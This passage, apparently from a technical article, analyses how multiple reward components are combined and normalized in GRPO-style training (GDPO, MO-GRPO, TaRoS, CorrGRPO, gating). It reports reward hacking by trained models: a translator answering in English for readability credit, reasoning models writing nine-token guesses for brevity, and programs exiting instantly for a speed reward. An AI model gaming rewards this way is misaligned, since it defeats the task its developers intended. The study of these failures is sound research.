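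### Averages and single outputs

Randomization fills in the dents only because the front describes averages. A viewer who receives one clip doesn't benefit from a good face in someone else's clip. A developer who judges policies by their average scores loses C's guarantee for each clip, and no choice of weights can restore it.

A different formula can select C. If the reward for a clip is the smaller of its two scores, C gets 0.55, while A, B and every mixture of them get 0.2, so training would favor C. But if the developer first averages each score over many clips and then takes the smaller average, the even mixture of A and B gets 0.6 and beats C again. Products and gates, which also combine each output's scores before averaging, can favor an output that does reasonably well on both.

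In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend Pareto optimality from average results to the whole distribution of results. They name autonomous driving as a field where people care about more than the average. Under this kind of comparison, the coin-tossing generator no longer counts as better than C merely because its averages are higher.

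### The dispute over a single reward

Beyond the choice of formula, researchers disagree about whether one number can express everything a designer wants. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimizes hunger still needs to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. The game-playing program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned from this to balance influence against territory in Go, which earlier researchers had struggled to formalize. Silver and colleagues add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They treat formulations with several objectives as special cases whose solutions do not usually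 generalize.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the special case is the single reward, since a list of rewards may have any length, including one. They make several further objections:

- Weighted sums cannot select solutions in the dents of a Pareto front.
- Some priorities, such as a strict order in which one objective always comes first, have no representation as a single number.
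- An agent that sees only the total has no basis for adapting when the preferences behind it change, whereas one that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once.
- Animals have several drives that work on different time scales. Pain calls for an immediate response, but hunger can wait for hours or days.

They also argue that a single reward would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behavior, even if it were enough to produce general intelligence.

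The objection about dents does not hold for the averages of randomized policies. It also applies only to weighted sums, while Silver and colleagues allow any single reward. For example, a single reward of 1 for clips with at least 0.5 on both qualities and 0 for all other clips selects C.

The objection about strict priorities is stronger. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences a single reward can represent. Preferences can be represented by the average of some number if and only if they meet the four conditions of standard expected utility theory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues add a fifth condition, about how preferences carry over from one step to the next, which ensures that the number can be a sum of rewards that each depend only on the latest step. Two of the four standard conditions rule out preferences that a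 developer might well have.

One requirement is continuity. If somebody prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there must be some probability at which a gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. A film studio that always puts the right face ahead of good physics violates this requirement. Suppose X is a clip with the right face and excellent physics, Y has the right face and mediocre physics, and Z has the wrong face and excellent physics. The studio prefers Y to any gamble with even a tiny chance of Z, and it prefers X for certain to Y. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as Y, so no single reward can represent the studio's preferences through its average.

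The other condition is independence, which means that if a person prefers one outcome to another, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both must not change the preference. A developer who is indifferent between A and B but prefers an even mixture, perhaps so that the service as a whole looks balanced, violates this condition. Any single reward that gives A and B clips the same value also gives every mixture that value, so the flat face occurs with any such reward, whether or not it is a weighted sum.

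A single reward is sufficient in principle for anyone whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions, and a preference for C over A and B can easily meet them. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable reward exists. Finding it may require knowing the right exchange rates before training, when the developer has not yet seen the alternatives. Vamplew and colleagues have the better practical argument, because separate scores let a developer postpone or revise the choice of exchange rates.

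### Helpfulness as compensation for a violation

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises a version of this dispute about safety. The paper objects that weighted sums are compensatory, so a high enough score for helpfulness can offset a severe violation. It adds that the total alone doesn't show whether a system stayed safe by being less useful or became useful by breaking a rule. It recommends keeping the scores separate and treating the most important rules as hard constraints.

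Their argument about compensation follows from the formula, while their experiment suggests that ordinary evaluations overlook failures to handle conflicting goals, disagreement between affected groups or missing information. They wrote 91 prompts involving these difficulties and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses fully recognized and handled the difficulty. The experiment did not compare models trained with different kinds of reward, so it does not show that weighted sums caused the failures.

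Whether a high score on one reward can offset a low score on another within a single answer depends on the range of the scores. If safety is either 0 or 1 with a weight of 2, and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1, every safe answer scores at least 2 and every unsafe one at most 1. An unsafe answer then can't outscore a safe one, however helpful it is.

A weighted sum can still trade safety for helpfulness across the policy as a whole. A model can't always tell which answers are unsafe, and a bolder style may make most answers more helpful but cause an occasional violation. Suppose safety has a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1. A cautious policy that is always safe and has an average helpfulness of 0.70 scores 2.70, while a bolder one that is safe 99% of the time and has an average helpfulness of 0.75 scores 2.73. Raising the safety weight to 10 reverses the order, with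 10.70 for the cautious policy and 10.65 for the bold one, but a bold policy with a violation rate of 0.1% would score 10.74. A larger safety weight lowers the violation rate at which a bold policy can still score higher, but doesn't reduce it to zero.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, where the task score has no upper limit. The probability of each choice is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the two objectives. Suppose the rule contributes 5 points and the task contributes its full value. The agent then breaks the rule with a probability of 1/(1 + e^2), or about 12%, for a task worth 3 points, and above 99% for a task worth 10. The probability approaches 1 as the task's value rises, even in situations where people never reward breaking the rule. Giving the task zero weight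 would prevent this, but the agent would then do badly in the many situations where people want the task completed.

In the model, an environment copies or discards agents according to their behavior. GRPO does not update a policy this way, and a verifier with a maximum score would cap the stakes. Brennan and colleagues also consider replacing a finite penalty with a hard prohibition. This can prevent a violation that would end a deployment, but if the designer has prohibited the wrong thing, the agent cannot discover the mistake from experience.

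## How normalization changes the weights

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation before it updates the model. When the reward has several components, the division also determines each component's effective weight, which is its influence on the update after normalization. This can differ greatly from the weight the designer assigned.

For a weighted sum, the effective weight follows from the formula for the advantage. The mean of the total is the weighted sum of the components' means, so the advantage of a rollout is

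A = [w_1 (r_1 − mean_1) + … + w_n (r_n − mean_n)] / std_total

Let z_k be the standardized score on component k, which is its distance from the group's mean in standard deviations. Then r_k − mean_k equals std_k × z_k, and the formula becomes

A = (w_1 std_1 / std_total) z_1 + … + (w_n std_n / std_total) z_n

Standardized scores all have the same spread, so their coefficients show how much each component matters. The coefficient for component k, its effective weight, is w_k × std_k / std_total. If the designer gives two components equal weights, the one that varies more within the group has the larger effective weight.

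Suppose four clips for one prompt receive these scores, with a weight of 1 on each component:

| Clip | Physics | Identity | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1 | 1.52 | +1.04 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1 | 1.48 | +0.96 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The standard deviation is about 0.014 for physics, 0.5 for identity and 0.5 for the total. The effective weights are therefore 0.028 for physics and 1.00 for identity, which gives identity about 35 times the influence of physics. A weight of 35 on physics would restore the balance, but only for this group. If all four clips for the next prompt show the right face, identity has a standard deviation of zero and the update depends only on physics.

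Effective weights also change during training. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail check is 0.5 when half of the rollouts pass, 0.24 when 15 of 16 pass, and zero when all pass. In a plain weighted sum, a check therefore gradually loses influence as its pass rate approaches 100%.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the weights are supposed to mean. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that a designer may intend the weights to apply to the raw scores. In that case, a gain of 0.02 in physics should count for very little next to a gain of 1 in identity, and the plain sum does what the designer wanted. The plain sum becomes a problem when the scores have no common unit. If a physics judge rates nearly every clip between 0.48 and 0.52, small gaps in its scores may reflect large differences in the physics.

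Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed what can happen when the component with the wider spread is the less important one. They trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, adding a score for accuracy to a score for readability. In the training curves they published, readability consistently varied more. They also asked a separate judge model to compare the trained models' translations with those of the original model. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were:

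| Version | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO produced the highest total reward but the worst translations. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in simple English, which earned 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues propose, standardizes each reward component within the group before adding the components together. They proved that if the components are uncorrelated, every component has the same correlation with the advantage, however widely its raw scores vary.

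### Different results with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA arrived at the same first step in January 2026 while addressing a different problem, which they call collapse. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two rollouts per prompt, if one rollout fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases and reinforces passing two checks no more strongly than passing one. (The advantages are −1 and +1 if the standard deviation formula divides by G instead of G − 1.)

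Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps:

1. For each prompt, standardize every component separately across the rollouts.
2. Multiply the standardized scores by their weights and add them.
3. Standardize the sums across the whole training batch, which contains many prompts.

In the two-rollout example, if one rollout fails both checks, the advantages after the second step are now −0.71 and +0.71 when the other passes one check, and −1.41 and +1.41 when it passes both. The third step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds reward components. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

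The method can also separate some rollouts that have equal totals. Clips A and B of the milk video had the same advantage under GRPO, although A had the worst face and B the best. GDPO treats the same scores as follows, if the last step uses only this group:

| Clip | Physics | Consistency | Identity | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.50 | +0.90 | −1.41 | +0.99 | +0.56 |
| B | −0.35 | +0.90 | +1.41 | +1.97 | +1.11 |
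| C | +0.12 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| D | −1.27 | −1.51 | 0 | −2.78 | −1.56 |

The update now favors B twice as strongly as A, but only because physics scores varied more than identity scores in this group, so standardizing made A's lead in physics count for less. If identity had varied more, A could have come out ahead. The method equalizes the components' influence without accounting for which loss matters more to a viewer.

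Some ties also remain. If three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on another, the two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites and cancel when the weights are equal. Liu and colleagues give this example but write that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages. Two equally weighted components cancel whenever they add up to the same total for every rollout. Unequal weights or a third component can break the tie.

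*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applied GDPO's normalization to continuous scores, which rarely tie exactly. It used three scores for image captions (correctness, coverage and language quality) and found that the normalization worked better than GRPO.

### The tool-calling test

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, with the format and correctness scores described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. The results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, are averages over five runs:

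| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO improved both accuracy and format over GRPO. The gains were smaller on a model with 3 billion parameters, where accuracy rose from 39.20% to 40.87% and format from 81.64% to 82.23%.

The simpler fix in the third row, not dividing by the standard deviation, preserves the difference between totals of 1 and 2, but the model trained this way could not produce the required format at all. The effective weights within a group cannot explain this, because dividing a whole group by one number does not change the balance between its components. The balance between prompts is a more likely reason. Two rollouts that differ only in format have totals at most 1 apart, while two that differ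 in correctness can be 6 apart. Dividing by the standard deviation brings both groups to the same scale. Without the division, prompts on which the rollouts differ only in format have little influence on the batch. The training curves in *SAW* (2026) fit this explanation. Under ordinary GRPO with equal weights on a similar tool-calling task, correctness saturated quickly while format was still changing.

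Olaleye and colleagues obtained less favorable results for GDPO with the same base model. They trained for 500 steps on single-turn problems, and the secondary rewards counted only if the accuracy score was above zero. Accuracy on new problems, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, was:

| Components | GRPO | GDPO | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | 0.479 | 0.474 | 7 |
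| Accuracy, format, length | 0.397 | 0.446 | 7 |
| Accuracy, format, length, structure | 0.519 | 0.516 | 2 |

GDPO was clearly ahead only with three components, where GRPO's results varied widely between runs. The two experiments differ in data, rewards and evaluation, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that GDPO's advantage depends on the set of rewards.

Many developers may be using the plain sum without having chosen it. NVlabs' *DLER GDPO*, the method's project page, includes the original code from TRL, a widely used training library. That code multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results before computing the group's statistics. A developer who sets the weights and keeps the library's other defaults therefore gets effective weights that depend on each reward's spread.

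### The cost of dividing by a small number

Standardizing each component keeps one with a narrow spread from being ignored, but it also enlarges meaningless differences. In the example with physics scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50, the third clip has the right face and a physics score only 0.02 below average. Its advantage under the plain sum is +0.96. Standardizing the two components separately gives it −1.41 for physics and +1 for identity, and the sum of −0.41 makes the clip less likely. That is the right result only if the 0.02 difference reflects a visible fault rather than the judge's imprecision.

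Pass-or-fail checks produce the same effect when nearly every rollout passes. If 15 of 16 rollouts pass, the mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242. Each pass gets +0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87, compared with +1 and −1 when half of the rollouts pass. (Using G − 1 to calculate the standard deviation gives −3.75 for the failure.) The failure makes up half of the component's total score in absolute value. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this concentration during training and found that GDPO often let a small number of rollouts dominate a prompt's update.

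A large penalty for a rare failure is useful if the check is exact, since the model gets few chances to learn from such cases. With a learned judge, false alarms tend to make up a larger share of rejections as the model improves. Suppose a face check wrongly rejects 5% of good clips, and the generator now gets the face wrong in only 1% of clips. Then about five of every six rejections are mistakes. Random mistakes mainly make training noisier, but if the check tends to reject faces seen from the side, the generator learns from the large penalties to keep people facing the camera.

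Dividing by a small standard deviation also causes problems with a single reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, all else being equal, the minimum error in the estimated update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples this minimum. In image generation, when a reward model gives nearly identical scores to all images for a prompt, normalization turns the tiny gaps into strong incentives. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage".

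*GARDO* (2025) found that just leaving out the standard deviation reduced reward hacking in image generation. In the tool-calling test, the same change brought correct formatting down to 0%. These results are compatible if it matters how reliable small differences are. A rule-based format check is either satisfied or not, so normalization enlarges a real difference, while the difference between two almost identical image scores may be mostly noise.

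### Turning saturated components down

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, take the opposite approach to GDPO. Their method for video generators, TaRoS, reduces the weight of components that no longer separate the rollouts. For each prompt, it calculates a utility for component j:

utility_j = h(mean_j − threshold_j) + β × (separation_j − separation_(j+1))

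The function h is a smooth step that rises as the group's mean score passes the component's threshold, and β sets how much the second term counts. Separation is the Hoyer sparsity index. For nonnegative scores, it ranges from 0, when all rollouts score the same, to 1, when only one rollout scores above zero. TaRoS subtracts the separation of the next component in the designer's list, or nothing for the last one. It then converts the utilities into weights that sum to 1, adds the weighted scores, and standardizes the total as GRPO does.

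Under the Hoyer index, a rare success raises a component's weight, while a rare failure lowers it. In a group of 16 rollouts, a check's separation is 1 when one rollout passes, 0.39 when eight pass, and 0.04 when 15 pass.

To see the difference from GDPO, suppose that eight of 16 clips pass a physics check and 15 pass an identity check, and that the clip with the wrong face has good physics. For TaRoS, let identity come first in the list, set β to 1 and both thresholds to 0.75, and use the standard logistic function for h. The weights are then 0.35 for identity and 0.65 for physics. The advantages, assuming that all groups in the batch look like this one, are:

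| Clips | Plain sum | GDPO | TaRoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right face, good physics (7) | +1.13 | +1.03 | +1.10 |
| Right face, bad physics (8) | −0.88 | −0.61 | −0.97 |
| Wrong face, good physics (1) | −0.88 | −2.36 | 0.00 |

GDPO discourages the wrong face most strongly. TaRoS doesn't discourage it at all, so a false alarm doesn't affect the generator, but a real decline in identity can also begin without a penalty. If more faces go wrong, the identity component separates the clips better and regains some weight. The penalty also depends on the order of the list. If physics comes first, the clip with the wrong face gets −0.55.

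TaRoS does not always reduce the weight of a saturated component by much. When every clip scores well on a component, the lack of separation between scores lowers its utility, but the high mean raises the utility's first term.

In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter video generator Wan2.1, training with TaRoS raised the total score on VBench, a benchmark of video quality, from 79.58 to 80.56. DanceGRPO, an earlier method that adds its rewards directly, reached 79.72 with the same judge model. But some individual measures fell below those of the original generator. Li and colleagues also report that reward variance stayed higher during training with TaRoS than with DanceGRPO, so saturation set in later.

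*DVAO* (2026) sets weights by spread more directly, weighting each standardized component in proportion to w_k × std_k. The factor std_k cancels the division by the standard deviation during standardization. Within a group, the components therefore have the same balance as in a plain weighted sum, and only the overall size of the advantages differs.

### Components that move together

Components with equal spreads can still have unequal influence, because correlated components reinforce or oppose each other. Suppose three standardized components have equal weights, and the first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other but are uncorrelated with the third. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, the first two each have a correlation of 0.84 with the advantage, while the third has only 0.47. LingBot-Video's overlapping judges could give prompt-following extra influence in this way.

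A negative correlation can do more damage. Verma tried to train a search agent with his own version of separate standardization. He also calls it GDPO but notes that it is not NVIDIA's method. The reward had five components: answer accuracy, support from the retrieved sources, and penalties for cost, redundancy and certain actions. None of four variants did better than his earlier method:

- The first standardized all five components and failed.
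- The second used components for search strategy and became unstable.
- The third made those components conditional and ran out of memory at about step 213.
- The fourth valued components by their marginal usefulness and had learned nothing by about step 250.

Verma's explanation is that the components were correlated, so improving one seemed to worsen another. Positive correlations would not have this effect, but he also observes that trajectories with good searches tend to cost more, which would make accuracy and the reward for low cost negatively correlated. Suppose their correlation is −0.5 and the cost reward's standard deviation is a tenth of accuracy's. If the two are simply added, accuracy has a correlation of 0.996 with the advantage. If each is standardized first, that correlation falls to 0.5, and the cost reward has as much influence as accuracy.

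These runs are weak evidence against GDPO itself. One of them ran out of memory, and the earlier method that succeeded differed in two other ways. It rewarded good search behavior only when the answer was correct, and it limited the updates that were making the model's outputs too uniform. The runs do show that standardizing rewards separately can undo a deliberate hierarchy among them. Verma advises developers to first log the variance of every component and make secondary rewards conditional on correctness, and then to normalize a secondary component only if its variance overwhelms the main reward.

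A more ambitious remedy is whitening, which turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with equal spread. Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, use it in Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO), the method they used to train the language model LongCat-Flash. RDPO first sorts the rollouts on each component, compresses large gaps between neighbors, and maps the results onto a bell curve so that an outlier cannot dominate. It then whitens the scores and adds them. Bai and colleagues report better instruction following and writing, with broadly competitive results in reasoning and coding.

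Whitening probably did little to balance the components in three of RDPO's four tasks, because those tasks have only two components each and RDPO adds the whitened scores with equal weights. If two standardized scores have correlation ρ, whitening them and adding the results gives their ordinary sum divided by √(1 + ρ). This changes the size of the advantage but not each component's share of it.

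Whitening can reverse a reward when the weights are unequal. Olaleye and colleagues proved that for two components with weights a and b, the component with the smaller weight gets a negative effective weight when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. They observed the reversal while training a model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for stating it in the required form. The format reward counted only for correct answers, so the two scores at first had a correlation of about 0.98. Whitening turned the weights of 1 and 0.3 into 2.94 and −2.01. During training, the average format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The model had learned to give correct answers in the wrong form because these now earned the largest advantages.

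### CorrGRPO and the weight of each prompt

Normalization also determines how much each prompt contributes to the batch. For a single pass-or-fail reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards if the algorithm divides by that standard deviation, and to the variance if it does not. A prompt on which 15 of 16 rollouts pass therefore counts 48% as much as an evenly split one under GRPO, which divides, and 23% as much without the division.

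Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, a paper from September 2026, change this part of the calculation for composite rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, whose square is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the components. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) A component with a wide spread dominates this sum. CorrGRPO leaves the numerator alone and replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

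A = (R − mean(R)) / √(sum of all correlations)

The sum runs over all pairs of components in both orders and includes each component's correlation of 1 with itself. Components that do not vary within the group add nothing to it.

In an example by Hu and colleagues, two reward components have a correlation of 0.98, and a third is almost unrelated to them but has a variance of 14.2. GRPO adds up the components' variances and covariances, which total 15.6, and divides by the square root, 3.94. The third component's variance makes up 91% of that total. CorrGRPO adds up the correlations instead, which total 5.39, and divides by the square root, 2.32. All advantages in the group are therefore 1.7 times as large as under GRPO.

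Because every rollout in a group gets the same multiplier, CorrGRPO does not change the relative effective weights within the group. The third component, which had nine times the spread of each of the others, keeps nine times their influence. Hu and colleagues prove that the reward-driven update for each prompt keeps its direction and changes only in size. Their method therefore redistributes influence among prompts. Groups whose scores barely differ get small advantages because the method does not divide by their small standard deviation. For a given gap between totals, groups with conflicting components get larger advantages than groups whose components agree. With two components, the divisor is 0.45 at a correlation of −0.9 and 1.95 at 0.9.

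The main test used Python programming. The reward was a weighted sum of seven components:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Required answer format | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Successful compilation | 0.05 |
| Running without errors | 0.25 |
| Passing all tests | 0.60 |
| Structural similarity to a reference solution | 0.30 |
| Running faster than the reference | 0.20 |

Several of these scores depend on one another. A program cannot run unless it compiles, for instance, and the speed reward requires passing all tests. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 problems and measured the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks:

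| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size, while GDPO was clearly better than GRPO only at the largest size. Because CorrGRPO and GRPO push in the same direction on any one prompt, their different results suggest that the balance between prompts can matter as much as the balance between components. CorrGRPO also did better than GRPO in tool calling and in most tests of agents that must resist malicious instructions.

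On the 228 test problems from the same collection as the training data, the largest model solved 55 after training with CorrGRPO and 36 after training with GRPO. But CorrGRPO did not improve the share of programs that ran without errors, a reward component with a weight of 0.25. That share was 80.7% both before and after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 85.5% after training with GRPO.

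## Paying for one quality only when another is met

Normalization can keep one component from dominating the others, but as long as the scores are added, a high score can still make up for a low one. Gating one score on another, multiplying the scores, or taking their minimum limits this.

A gate, as Liu and colleagues define it, counts a component r_k in full if another component r_l reaches a threshold t, and as zero otherwise. A product multiplies the scores, and a minimum takes the lowest one. The table shows the results of all three for policies A (1.0 on physics, 0.2 on identity), B (0.2 on physics, 1.0 on identity) and C (0.55 on both), with every gate's threshold set at 0.5.

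| Policy | Sum | Sum, identity gated on physics | Sum, each gated on the other | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3025 | 0.55 |

A single gate still selects A, because it guards against poor physics but not poor identity. Gating in both directions, taking the product, or taking the minimum all select C. In a GRPO group with one clip of each type, switching from the sum to the product changes C's advantage from −1.41 to +1.41.

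The formulas differ in how much a high score can still make up for a low one. Once both gates are open, a gain in one score again offsets an equal loss in the other, so a clip with 1.0 and 0.5 beats one with 0.7 on both. Under a product, the effect of changing one score depends on the other. Policy A would lose only 0.02 if its physics score fell by 0.1, but would gain 0.1 if its identity score rose by 0.1. However, a product sets no minimum for either score, and a clip with 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.36, more than C. Taking the minimum of the two scores prevents a high score from making up for a low one, but it also gives no credit for improving the higher score.

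When the gating check is pass-or-fail, a gate is simply a multiplication. *StructReward* (2026) trains models that reason about images with the reward

R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

where "steps" measures how well the reasoning matches a reference solution. If every score runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer can earn up to 1.21 and a wrong one at most 0.10, even though matching steps carry three times the weight of correctness.

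### Short answers and correct answers

Liu and colleagues tested a gate on mathematics. They trained three reasoning models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writing less is easier than solving the problem. With their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO. The change was more abrupt in a similar experiment in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five steps as accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090.

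The obvious response is to give length a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model, and cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. They then paid for brevity only when the answer was correct, with these results on AIME:

| Training of the 7B model | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
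|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the gate turned a loss of accuracy into a gain but also led to more over-long answers. The weight became a usable control, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers. On the four other benchmarks, however, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points and never improved GRPO's.

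*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why small weights offer little protection under GRPO. On a hard problem, a whole group may contain no correct answer, so the rollouts differ only in length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight. If half of the wrong answers are short, they get +1 and the long ones get −1, whether brevity has a weight of 1 or 0.01. GDPO applies its weights after standardizing, so a smaller weight softens the push toward brevity in such a group, but correctness still does nothing to counter it. With a gate, every rollout in the group earns zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

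Li and colleagues also compared the formulas directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens:

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Mean length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
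| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Under both weighted sums, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. The minimum did no better, although it gives no reward for a short wrong answer. This is probably because it also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so the model gets no credit for the reasoning that solves harder problems. A product would give the same rewards as the minimum here, since both scores are 0 or 1. The gate gives 0.5 for a long correct answer and 1 for a short correct one, so the model still has a reason to learn the main task when its answers are long.

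The same experiments show that weights that work for one model can fail for another. Li and colleagues deliberately added a reward for negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 barely hurt Qwen3-4B, which solved 61.6% of problems, but reduced the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4.0%. With the gate, Qwen3-4B solved 63.2% and Qwen3-1.7B solved 49.4%.

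### When no rollout passes

Gating can also leave GRPO with no training signal. Suppose a clip must pass three independent gates to receive any reward, and the generator passes each one 20% of the time. Only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of clips receive a reward. The probability that a group of 16 has no rewarded clips is 0.992^16, or about 88%, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. The probability would be 52% with two gates and 3% with one.

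Developers can reduce this problem by ordering the checks so that each depends on the one before it, and rewarding each stage. The programming reward that Hu and colleagues used does this for syntax, compilation, running without errors and passing every test. Suppose there are three stages, and 20% of the programs that reach each stage pass it. Complete success is as rare as before, but only 3% of groups contain no program that passes the first stage, and the model learns something from the rest.

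Rewards for intermediate steps can also encourage useless programs. A program that runs without errors but computes nothing useful receives 0.35 of the 0.95 available in this chain, which may be the most the model can get on a problem it can't solve. Such a program can't also receive the speed bonus, which requires passing all tests. Li and colleagues left out this condition when they rewarded programs for finishing within 3 milliseconds, too fast for any correct solution to their problems, and added this to the reward for correctness. After training, 91% of Qwen3-4B's programs exited at once, and the share of problems solved within four attempts fell from 45.9% to 10.8%. When only correct programs could receive the speed reward, the share rose instead to 58.5%.

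The main check itself can also give partial credit. In their programming experiment, Liu and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the main reward and counted brevity only when every test passed. On one set of contest problems, the average share of tests passed rose from 47.3% to 65.8% under GDPO, and the share of over-long answers fell from 83.0% to 14.3%. They did not train with an ungated length reward on these problems, so how much the gate contributed is unknown.

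Some methods use partial credit only while it is needed. *VeriGate* (2026) trains on the final verdict whenever a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. It uses a model to score the individual reasoning steps only if every rollout has failed. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), which learns to shorten quantum circuits, first rewards each step by how close it comes to the goal, then continues training with a reward of 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. Adding the second phase gave better results than partial credit alone. This order makes sense because the strict reward is informative only after the model has begun to succeed.

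A soft gate opens gradually. Verma adopted one for his search agent after a plain weighted sum had let exact-match accuracy fall from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward rose. His formula is

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × auxiliary

where F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, σ is the logistic function, and the auxiliary term combines the other four components of his reward, three of which are penalties. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. In his comparison, the agent did worse without the gate, though training did not collapse.

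Verma warns that this gate closes too if F1 is near zero on almost every rollout, and he advises starting such tasks with supervised examples, partial credit or easier problems. The gate also multiplies the penalties, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for redundant searches. A designer who wants to discourage redundant searches in all cases has to leave that penalty outside the gate.

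### Strict priority orders

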